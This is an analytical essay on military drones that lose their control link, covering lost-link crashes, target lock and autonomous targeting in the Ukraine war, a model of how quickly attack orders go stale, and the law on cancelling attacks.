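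The return of the link can also be dangerous. In the early 2020s, a Reaper at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada lost its uplink as it touched down and began an automatic go-around, a climb away from the runway for another attempt. The go-around was working until the uplink returned and the crew's control settings apparently replaced the automatic ones. The aircraft slowed and stalled four seconds after the link came back. The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward and pitched the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse, and the aircraft hit the runway. The U.S. Air Force found that the crew had not followed the go-around procedure or checked the throttle and pitch settings while the aircraft was out of contact.

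### How many accidents involve a lost link

The best available figure comes from The Washington Post, which found that links failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of major US military drone accidents. The Post used freedom-of-information requests to obtain more than 50,000 pages of investigation reports and other records. The records document 418 major crashes between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were in Class A, the most severe category, which covers accidents that destroyed the aircraft or did at least $2 million in damage.

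The newspaper applies the share to the "worst crashes" in one place and to the accidents it examined in another, so it is not entirely clear which crashes are meant. The share most likely refers to the 194 Class A accidents, because the military withheld basic details of the other 224, including dates and locations. That would mean at least 49 crashes in a little over 12 years.

The lost link did not necessarily cause those crashes, because an aircraft that loses electrical power also loses its radio. On 20 November 2009, an armed Predator disappeared 20 minutes after taking off from Kandahar, and searchers gave up after two days. Troops came across the wreckage five weeks later, seven miles from the base. A short-circuited alternator cable had cut the power, which would also have shut off the transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's position.

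Investigators often have too little evidence to separate cause from effect. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost its return link over Afghanistan on 20 April 2009 and did not come back. Searchers found the wreck the next day, downwind of its last reported position (U.S. Air Force, 2009). Another Predator lost its return link on 13 May and vanished, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) records no crash site.

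On 4 September 2017, a Predator flying normally at 13,000 feet lost its satellite link. The crew worked through the emergency checklist but could not restore the link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* reports that officials could not establish why it had broken. The U.S. Air Force named the lost link and the failure to restore it as the cause of the accident. This explains why the crew could not intervene, but not why the aircraft didn't fly home, as a Predator with a sound airframe, enough fuel and a good lost-link plan should have.

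The same uncertainty surrounds the US Navy's loss of an MQ-4C Triton, a high-altitude surveillance drone priced at about $238 million, on 9 April 2026. TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* reports that the drone seemed to be returning to its base in Sicily when it dropped from about 50,000 feet to below 10,000. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) adds that its transponder signalled a lost link and then a general emergency, and that its last signal came from the middle of the Persian Gulf as the drone headed towards Iran. The Aviationist considered equipment failure more likely than jamming. A single fault could have disabled the link first and the aircraft soon afterwards, so the lost link may have been an early symptom of that fault.

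Later counts are less useful for estimating the share of accidents that involved a lost link. Drone Wars' *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) lists 254 crashes of large military drones from 2009 to 2018, covering 19 countries and drawn from official investigations, freedom-of-information responses and press reports. It has some information about the cause for only 56% of them, mostly from US investigations. Its summary names lost link as one of several causes but gives no percentage. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* also names lost link as a main factor in Predator and Reaper accidents. It reports four Class A accidents in 292,000 Reaper flight hours in the 2017 financial year, or about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. The Washington Post had given 3.17 for roughly the five years to 2014. Reapers were crashing less often, but the share of crashes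 that involved lost links could have risen or fallen.

Stray long-range drones are even harder to count. Romania's Ministry of National Defence described tracking one across the north-east of the country, losing it on radar near the border and finding it again six minutes later over Moldova, where it crashed. A radar track shows where a drone went, but not whether it ever had a communications link. Many long-range attack drones follow a route that their operators loaded before launch, and a drone with faulty navigation can leave that route without any change in its communications.

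These figures can't be used to calculate the chance that a lost link will end in a crash, because accident files leave out the outages that ended safely. There were probably many of these. The Washington Post reported that most outages lasted only a few seconds and did no harm, and several pilots told investigators that they rarely worried about an outage until it had lasted more than a few minutes. One Predator pilot said that after three to five minutes he began to suspect the aircraft was not coming back.

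### Shooting down one's own drone

Operators who still have contact with a failing drone can choose where it crashes. Six times between 2006 and 2012, US pilots deliberately flew drones with failing engines into mountainsides, because military guidelines treated a crash on a remote peak as safer than a landing that might fail. Once contact is lost, shooting the drone down may be the only way to choose where it crashes.

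On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a crewed aircraft took "proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote northern area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gave more detail, citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E fighter from Bagram hit the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile before the drone could reach Tajikistan. The drone's controller regained the link at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

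Neither account explains why the Reaper held its course instead of circling or turning back. The late return of the link shows how hard it can be to time an interception. A runaway drone flying at 300 km/h towards a border 150 kilometres away will cross it in 30 minutes. If a fighter needs 20 minutes to take off and reach the drone, the commander can wait ten minutes for contact before sending the fighter, and perhaps a few more before ordering it to fire. Waiting longer gives the link more time to recover but risks letting an armed aircraft into another country.

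On 4 May 2023, Ukraine lost control of one of its own Bayraktar TB2 drones over Kyiv and shot it down. Drone Wars' *Drone Crash Database* lists the case based on press reports. Falling wreckage was a danger to the city, but so was an uncontrolled drone that would have come down somewhere anyway.

A shoot-down also depends on finding the drone. The Army did not know that its Shadow was flying toward Colorado. When the Predator vanished in September 2017, neither radar controllers nor a fighter already in the area could identify it with certainty where it had lost contact or along its expected route home.

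## Completing an attack after the link is lost

Predators and Reapers normally fly home when they lose contact, because their owners want to recover them. A one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target, and in the last seconds of a dive it is too low and too fast to turn back. Many one-way drones in Ukraine therefore have target lock, which lets them track and strike a target without further commands once the operator has marked it.

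### From the mark to the impact

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, tested its software on an old Lada while a reporter from WhoWhatWhy watched. The operator flew a small drone towards the car and locked on. The drone then took over the steering and dived. Just before impact, the operator took back control and broke off the attack so that the car could be used in the next test.

Once the target is marked, the software repeats a short cycle until impact. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes the drone as storing an image of the target. The software looks for the best match in each new camera frame, measures how far that match is from the aiming point and steers to close the gap. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking on a decent camera. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, told Business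 Insider that final lock-on and guidance were relatively easy to automate. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of the interview, he said developers could do it with a free image-processing library and a machine-learning algorithm.

In the test, the drone began steering itself when the operator locked on, while the link was still working. If the link had dropped a second later, the drone would have flown the same path and the operator could not have stopped it from hitting the car. Target lock therefore doesn't depend on a timeout, which matters because a dive can be over before a typical five-second timeout runs out.

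Some drones that keep flying after losing their signal may not be tracking a target. In 2024, TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* noted that early footage might show an autopilot holding its course. Holding course is enough to hit a parked vehicle, but a truck at 60 km/h covers 150 metres in nine seconds, so a drone has to track the truck to hit it.

Following the target is difficult because its image grows as the drone approaches. On a camera 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a six-metre truck is about 7 pixels long at 500 metres and 67 pixels long at 50 metres. The software has to keep updating its stored image of the truck, and if smoke or a tree covers the truck during an update, the software can end up tracking something else, such as the tree. The Institute for the Study of War reported that footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3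 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

The operator decides that the object is an enemy vehicle, that it is worth using a drone on and that the attack should start now. After that, the software locates the vehicle in the image many times a second and steers the drone toward it. It doesn't check again whether the vehicle is military, or whether civilians have walked up to it. A tracking error can also send the drone at something that nobody selected. US policy would still class the drone as semi-autonomous.

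### Ukrainian and Russian practice

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses combat lessons for the 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones have target lock. He said operators often lose the signal before impact, partly because of Russian jamming and partly because of how the drones are built.

One of his examples was the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone made by the US company Perennial Autonomy. It can communicate through an onboard Starlink terminal, but steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes make the antenna lose the satellite. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

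The manufacturer publishes few details, so *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) relies on Russian examinations of wreckage and on press reports. It gives a typical lock-on distance of 300 to 500 metres and a top diving speed of 200 km/h. At that speed, the drone hits five to nine seconds after lock-on. At 100 km/h, its lowest cruising speed, it would take up to 18 seconds. Shumlianskyi also mentions misses in which the automatic dive failed to allow for small obstacles. In other cases, a Hornet changed target and attacked infantry, which he took as a sign that infantry might be on its list of priority targets. An operator's change of mind or a tracking error could also explain the switch.

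Ukrainian companies sell similar functions. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 is a guidance module that crews can fit to different drones. After the operator picks the target, the module tracks it and completes the attack if the link fails. Ukraine's defence ministry says the operator of the LITAVR, made by F-Drones, controls only its speed in the final phase.

Manufacturers can also build a drone that locks onto its target by itself but doesn't continue the attack if it loses its link. Blaze, an interceptor made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, locks onto other aircraft by itself once a person has confirmed the attack, but destroys itself if it loses its link. That default probably suits an interceptor better than a drone attacking trucks, because interceptors often fly over the towns they defend, and one that missed its target could fall on the town below.

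Satellite links can also fail because the supplier restricts them. In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian users found that terminals on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, disconnected above about 160 km/h. According to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, the limit was gone by 24 October but returned in November. President Zelenskyy said SpaceX appeared to have imposed the limit, according to the Associated Press's *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026).

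A Hornet with such a terminal would stay under the limit while cruising at 100 to 120 km/h and exceed it only in a fast dive, when target lock can take over. But the disruption evidently affected more than the final dive. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder* relays an Institute for the Study of War report in which Ukrainian military sources described heavier drone losses and cancelled missions. A crew that loses contact before finding a target cannot use target lock.

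Russian crews have had the same problem. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on 1 February 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. In 2024 and early 2025, after difficulties with machine learning at the front, both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers cannot affect. By July 2026, Russia also appeared to be trying a drone with no operator link. Litnarovych (2026) reported in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* that a Molniya attack drone that hit a Ukrainian facility had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. If it did fly without a link, its last instruction was whatever the crew loaded before launch.

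### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) attacked Russian air bases with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed. Trucks had carried the drones deep into Russia. Three days later, the SSU said in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* that some of the drones had lost their signal and switched to a planned route using artificial intelligence. It said each warhead then went off automatically on contact with a specific target. The SSU claimed hits on 41 aircraft.

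People had chosen the targets in advance. The service's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said each operator received a specific aircraft to attack, a route and a model of the terrain, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare* adds that pilots in Kyiv guided 117 drones over mobile phone networks. A drone that lost its signal would therefore have had a route and a target to fall back on.

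Outside estimates of the damage are much lower than the Ukrainian claim. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared video of the attack with satellite images from before and after, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, for a total of at most 22. US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).

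The claim about lost signals is harder to check. Janes saw software for ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot, on the pilots' screens, with waypoints set for automatic flight. This fits the claim that the drones carried stored routes. But Janes only quoted the security service's account of what happened after the signal loss, and overhead images of a burnt-out bomber can't show whether a pilot or an autopilot steered the drone that hit it.

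The official account may also describe fairly simple technology. ArduPilot can fly a stored mission without a link or artificial intelligence. A warhead that goes off on contact may just have an impact fuse, and a parked bomber doesn't need tracking. Later accounts made the technology sound more advanced. In UNIAN's retelling of the Business Insider report, the warheads activated when the drones detected their targets. The operation is good evidence that Ukraine planned for lost links, but it reveals little about whether a drone can recognise a target by itself.

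### How often the drones hit

Pilots told the Wall Street Journal that about one in five FPV drones without target lock hit their targets, depending on the pilot's skill. The newspaper's report, *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies*, describes jamming as the main Russian countermeasure. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said the share of drones that hit was constantly falling, according to Euromaidan Press. A fair comparison of drones with and without target lock would therefore need figures from the same months.

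In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the success rate of drone attacks at 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. It adds that a crew needs one or two drones per target with autonomous navigation, instead of eight or nine. These claims are consistent, since a crew needs an average of about eight drones for one hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. But one may have been calculated from the other, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. The round ranges also look more like estimates than a count of recorded flights.

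The size of the jump is a reason for caution. To go from at most 20% to at least 70%, autonomous navigation would have to save at least half of all drones launched. That is plausible where jamming brings down most drones, but less so where they fail for other reasons. An officer in Ukraine's First Azov Corps, whose crews attack Russian supply roads with Hornets and other drones, said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that electronic warfare made up only about 10% of efforts to stop drones. He also listed nets, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns. His figure describes effort, not drones lost, and front-line FPV crews probably face far more jamming, but target lock does not protect a drone from shotgun fire.

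There is better evidence that target lock works at all. Russian forces intercepted video from a Ukrainian drone that stayed locked on its target after losing its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. The drone was evidently still transmitting, so it may have lost only the pilot's commands. An operator from Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, said he could not have hit one tank without the guidance, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. His account is credible, but crews are more likely to tell reporters about their successes than their failures.

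Hits are also hard to count because the link that carries the commands often carries the video too, so a crew that loses it may never see whether the drone hit. Azov crews sometimes send a second drone to watch, which solves the problem for those attacks. None of these figures comes from a proper test, in which the same crews would fly with target lock switched on and off at random and someone else would judge the results from a separate camera.

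### From a marked target to a type of target

Target lock needs a person to mark one object, whereas a drone that searches an area picks its own target of a given type. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in 2025 that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently. By 2026, the Hornet drone could do much of this. It highlights and classifies objects, and the operator approves a target before the drone strikes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*.

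Once a drone can do that, very little code separates the two kinds of attack. In outline, the program might be:

```
candidates = find_vehicles(camera_image)
target = operator_choice(candidates)
steer_to(target)
```

If the software selects the best match from the candidate targets, the drone no longer needs an operator. The technology for this has existed for some time. In 2024, the Ukrainian volunteer group Wild Hornets, which does not make the Hornet, showed an FPV drone that outlined people in green and turned the chosen one red. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* judged that the drone was probably finding and tracking people automatically, though a person could still lock on to the target.

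The change could also be part of the lost-link default. If the link drops while the drone is waiting for the operator to choose a target, the software needs a rule for what to do next. The drone could break off, keep waiting or attack the best match. Under the last rule, it would attack only approved targets while it had contact and pick its own when it lost contact. Someone watching the drone fly could not tell which rule it had.

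For now, policy keeps an operator involved in the Azov crews' attacks. The Azov officer said that the whole process could run without human involvement if necessary, but that his unit leaves the decision to the operator. According to Janes, Perennial Autonomy said when discussing another of its drones that it does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement.

The small change in code makes the attack depend much more on the recognition software. Suppose a drone passes 200 vehicles on a road, 20 of them military, and its software flags 90% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. It flags 18 military vehicles and 9 civilian ones. An operator who looks carefully can reject the nine. If no operator is checking and the drone attacks a flagged vehicle at random, it has a one in three chance of hitting a civilian one.

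Even when an operator is available, their approval may be a weak check. ARI, a US policy group, argued in April 2026 that time pressure and trust in the machine turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. If so, an operator reviewing one flagged truck after another would catch fewer of the nine.

Some reports suggest that drones have already attacked without an operator's choice, but the evidence is thin. A Ukrainian manufacturer claimed that its autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a one-time test. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of bodies in the area, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones were responsible, according to AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*, which summarises a New Scientist report. That inference is weak because the area was under attack from many weapons.

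*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. The code can show what the drone was able to recognise, but unless the computer also kept a log, it is weaker evidence that nobody had marked the target on that flight.

### Whether the drone should carry on

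The case for carrying on is clearest in the final dive. If a Hornet drone stops steering four seconds before it reaches a marked truck, its live warhead may hit a house beside the road instead. Carrying on can therefore be safer for civilians, and it avoids wasting the drone.

Armies also have wider reasons to want this function. A weapon that fails whenever it loses contact gives the opponent a cheap defence, such as a jammer on every truck. Shumlianskyi wrote that the Hornet's automatic dive makes most vehicle-mounted jammers ineffective. A short-handed army also benefits if each operator can supervise several drones. ARI wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, but it still considers the loss of communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy, since a weapon without autonomy may stop working when the link is lost.

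ARI objects that if nobody can recall a weapon, nobody can correct a mistake, and it considers the risk of unintended attacks and escalation highest in these conditions. Jamming tends to be heaviest where the fighting is, which is also where people and vehicles move unpredictably. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites CSIS as saying that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions at any time, but they can do so only while the link works. Attackers also have a duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which is hard to do without a link.

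Losing the link can also remove evidence of the attack. Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that weapons working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it harder to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. An onboard recorder could help, but the explosion would probably destroy it.

The strength of the objection depends mostly on how long the drone flies after a person last saw the target. In a dive of five to nine seconds, an operator with a perfect link would have time to notice one thing and react to it. That could save someone's life, but the chance is small, and I think carrying on is the better default in most such cases. A drone that loses contact early may fly unsupervised for much longer. At 110 km/h, a Hornet takes almost two hours to fly 200 kilometres. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* used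 the same distance to illustrate the danger, since an error along the way could turn the drone against friendly forces or civilians. He still expected that a drone might lose contact near its target and then search for it alone.

Commercial and military incentives favour longer flights without contact. Makarchuk said Brave1 was already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Business Insider that he expected "practically autonomous" operations in combat within 12 months. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that these incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

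## When the last instruction is out of date

A drone that hits its target two hours after losing contact acts on information at least two hours old, even if the order was sound when the operator gave it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says that autonomous systems do exactly what people programmed them to do, which makes them reliable or maddening depending on whether the program was right for that moment.

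The drone flying to the military vehicle at the crossroads could easily arrive too late. The vehicle may have driven away. Even if the drone can follow it, the vehicle may no longer be a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while it does that job, but it looks the same to a camera after the army hands it back.

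The people around the target can change too. Civilians may walk up to the vehicle, or friendly troops may capture the crossroads and start using the vehicle. The soldiers inside may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law protects them from that moment. The ICRC notes that a person's status can change within seconds and that the signs are easy to misread. Canada and the United States take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoot. An unsure operator can wait and look again, but only if the link works.

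Sometimes headquarters learns something new even though nothing has changed at the crossroads. A second source may report that the vehicle is an ambulance, or that the army's own scouts are driving it. In that case the order was wrong from the start, but headquarters can't send the drone a correction because the link is lost.

### How quickly an order decays

A simple model treats these events as random and equally likely at any minute of the flight. Suppose the vehicle leaves on average once in 30 minutes, civilians come close once in 90 minutes and friendly troops arrive once in 180 minutes. If the events are independent, their rates add up:

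1/30 + 1/90 + 1/180 = 1/20

Something therefore invalidates the order once in 20 minutes on average. The chance that the order still holds after t minutes is

P(t) = e^(−t/20)

which is 78% after 5 minutes, 37% after 20 and 5% after an hour. These rates are illustrative, not measurements.

In the model, an order has a more than 99% chance of staying valid during a Hornet's nine-second dive. If the same drone flies 200 kilometres at 110 km/h without contact, the chance that the order is still valid when the drone arrives is about 0.4%.

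The time t starts when someone last confirmed that the attack was right and could still have stopped it. If the operator was watching the crossroads through a second drone when the link failed, t was zero then. If the operator was relying on a half-hour-old report, the chance had already fallen to 22% by the time the drone lost contact.

### When to stop

How long the drone should continue depends on what a mistake would cost. Let V be the value of a right attack and C the cost of a wrong one, and count an attack that the drone breaks off as zero. The expected result of continuing is

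P·V − (1 − P)·C

This is positive only while P is greater than C/(V + C). Replacing P with e^(−t/20) and taking logarithms gives the expiry time, after which the order should no longer authorise the attack:

t = 20 ln(1 + V/C) minutes

| Cost of a wrong attack | Minimum chance that the order still holds | Expiry time |
|---|---|---|
| Half of V | 33% | 22.0 minutes |
| Equal to V | 50% | 13.9 minutes |
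| Four times V | 80% | 4.5 minutes |
| Ten times V | 91% | 1.9 minutes |

At 110 km/h, a drone covers about 25 kilometres in 13.9 minutes and about 8 kilometres in 4.5 minutes. Designers can build a time limit into the order itself.

In the formula, t is the age of the order at impact. Suppose a drone with a limit of 13.9 minutes loses contact 15 minutes from its target, just after the operator last confirmed the attack. Its software can immediately calculate that the order will expire before the drone arrives. The drone might still fly towards the target in case contact resumes, but the attack is no longer worth making without a new confirmation.

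Breaking off can also do harm, as it does when a drone in its final dive stops steering and hits a house. If breaking off costs B, the limit becomes

t = 20 ln((V + C)/(C − B)) minutes

With C at four times V and B equal to V, the limit rises from 4.5 to 10.2 minutes. If breaking off is at least as harmful as a wrong attack, the formula sets no limit. But orders should expire sooner for a drone that can fly home and attack again the next day, because its owner gains something by breaking off.

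### Where the model fails

Different targets need very different time limits. If an order stays valid for an average of τ minutes, the limit is τ ln(1 + V/C) minutes. When C is four times V, the limit is almost a week for a bunker if orders against it stay valid for an average of 30 days. For a truck that stops for an average of three minutes, the limit is 40 seconds.

The law makes a similar distinction. The ICRC considers tanks, radars and warships to be military by nature, so their status is fairly stable. A hotel is a military objective only in certain circumstances, such as while troops are staying there. But stable status does not settle whether an attack is lawful, because the expected harm to civilians can still change. If families start sheltering beside a bunker at night, for example, the expected harm depends on the hour of the attack.

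The model also assumes that a valid order is equally likely to become invalid in any given minute. Real changes often follow a timetable, as when a factory shift ends, a curfew lifts or a ceasefire begins. If workers leave a factory at 18:00, an order to strike the road outside should expire before then, however long orders stay valid on average. Some changes also reverse. A bus may pass the vehicle and be gone a minute later, but the model treats the order as permanently invalid.

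Losing contact may be a sign that conditions are changing faster than usual, because jamming is heaviest near the fighting. If orders there last 5 minutes on average instead of 20, a drone using the 13.9-minute limit could attack when its order had only a 6% chance of still being right, rather than the 50% or more its designers intended.

The value of the attack can fall as well. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argued that destroying a command post gives a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. An attack expected to kill five civilians might therefore be proportionate early on and excessive later. The value can also fall during a single flight. A tank firing on friendly troops is a more valuable target than the same tank an hour later, when it is far from the front.

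People do not agree on how to value some harms, including harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, thought that commanders could program a weapon with a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They suggested that a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A person would have to set the limit, and it would have to be either very conservative or adjustable. In response to such proposals, the ICRC says that legal judgements about targets are hard to reduce entirely to a formula.

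Part of this disagreement is about what software can measure, but the law also sets a limit that no software can remove. An attacker may not direct an attack at civilians, however large V is. A commander can therefore use the formula to decide when to give up an otherwise lawful attack, but not to justify an unlawful one.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, deals directly with attacks that turn out to be wrong. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if any of these things becomes apparent:

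- the target is not a military objective
- the target has special protection, as a hospital does
- the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that most of the protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law, which also binds countries that have not joined.

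Critics of weapons that continue without contact can argue that attackers must be able to cancel an attack, that nobody can cancel an attack by a weapon that is out of contact, and that using such a weapon therefore breaches this article.

The text requires attackers to act when a problem "becomes apparent". It does not require them to keep every weapon under control until impact, as the argument assumes. If the drone's camera was the only view of the crossroads and its link has failed, the attackers may not know that a bus has arrived, so the duty to cancel may never arise.

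The case is harder if a second drone shows the bus stopping beside the vehicle and the operator tries to call off the attack but cannot get through. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated its understanding that Article 57(2)(b) binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the operator has not broken the rule, but the commander may still have been wrong to send the drone.

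How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts depends on when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about when that is for weapons that choose their own targets. The ICRC argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because the weapon needs no human input after that. If so, the duty would apply throughout a drone's two-hour search for a target. If the attack began only when the drone picked a target, the duty might apply for just a few seconds.

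### The comparison with shells and missiles

Defenders of these weapons can reply that armies have always used weapons they cannot recall. A gunner cannot call back a shell, and many missiles accept no new instructions after launch. Armies did not give up artillery when they accepted Article 57. This is a good answer to the claim that any weapon beyond recall is unlawful.

It is less helpful for judging a particular flight, because it leaves out how the flight time compares with how long the order stays valid. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the AGM-129A, a since-retired US cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which would take about four hours to fly that far at 800 km/h. The table compares such a flight with shorter ones, using the same decay model and invented averages for how long each order stays valid.

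| Attack | Time beyond recall | Average life of the order | Chance that the order still holds at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in its final dive at a parked truck | 9 seconds | 20 minutes | 99% |
| Shell fired at a parked truck | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 95% |
| Cruise missile fired at a bunker | 4 hours | 30 days | 99% |
| Drone flying 200 km to a parked truck | 109 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.4% |

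A shell is a fair comparison for the dive, and the cruise missile shows that a long flight can be acceptable against a target that lasts. Neither comparison justifies sending a drone on a two-hour flight without contact to reach a truck. Firing the cruise missile at the truck would be open to the same objection, since the order would almost certainly be invalid by the time the missile arrived.

The drone also differs from a shell in flight, which cannot turn away. A drone has an autopilot and usually a camera, and its makers can program it to break off when it loses contact. Schmitt and Thurnher consider the duty to choose the least harmful means the key to the dispute over autonomous weapons. Under that duty, an attacker must use a human-controlled weapon if it would cause less harm to civilians, provided that this neither lowers the chance of success nor puts the operator at significant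 risk. The same reasoning would favour a drone that breaks off over one that carries on, if both would do the job equally well.

Where jamming is heavy, a drone that breaks off its attack whenever it loses contact may hardly ever reach its target. The law requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on military considerations, so a commander could reasonably choose a drone that continues. That choice is easier to defend when the target is a tank a minute away than when it is a truck 200 kilometres away.

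### The decision at launch

If nobody can correct the weapon later, most of the legal responsibility falls on the decision to launch it. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that using an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since a person last programmed it. One of their examples is a weapon whose settings rely on a study of when and where people in the target area normally move. People's routines change, so the weapon may attack based on outdated information. They also wrote that commanders who expect jamming should recognise that launch will probably be their last chance to make such judgements. A commander who sends a drone into known jamming cannot easily claim that the loss of contact was unforeseeable.

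The ICRC is stricter about what the person launching an autonomous weapon must foresee. It says users must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, taking account of all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes. It thinks users can do this only under tight constraints. If a weapon attacks utility trucks because soldiers use them, for example, the user would have to rule out civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

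Strictly, the paper's analysis does not cover target lock, since the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely for locking on to a target that somebody has already chosen. But Article 57 applies to every attack, and time has much the same effect on an order to hit one marked truck. The operator of a drone with target lock has an easier task, with only one target to consider, but must still judge what will be true of that target later.

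Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that when a target is chosen in advance, the operator must verify before launch that it is a military objective. He argues that the operator cannot fully do this for a drone told to find any vehicle of a certain type, because the duty applies to the actual vehicle the drone will hit, and nobody knows before launch which one that will be. He concludes that verification must continue after activation, which conflicts with the ICRC's view that people must complete the assessment beforehand. If Sari is right, a drone that loses contact while searching leaves part of this legal duty unfinished, and no operator can complete it.

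The law does not specify how long a check remains valid. Sari notes that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2021, treated this as an open question, along with whether anyone must keep the check up to date after activation. The expiry formula offers one way to calculate how long a check remains valid, but only if commanders can estimate how quickly each kind of order becomes invalid.

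### A standing rule and a friendly aircraft

An instruction can be wrong for the situation even if nobody has missed an order cancelling it. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the battery's crew had followed the self-defence rules then in force.

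The Tornado had just begun its descent at almost 18,000 feet. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

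The rule was too broad for this war because engineers had programmed the computer to recognise the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a descending Tornado met its criteria. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. Training made the problem worse by teaching crews to engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

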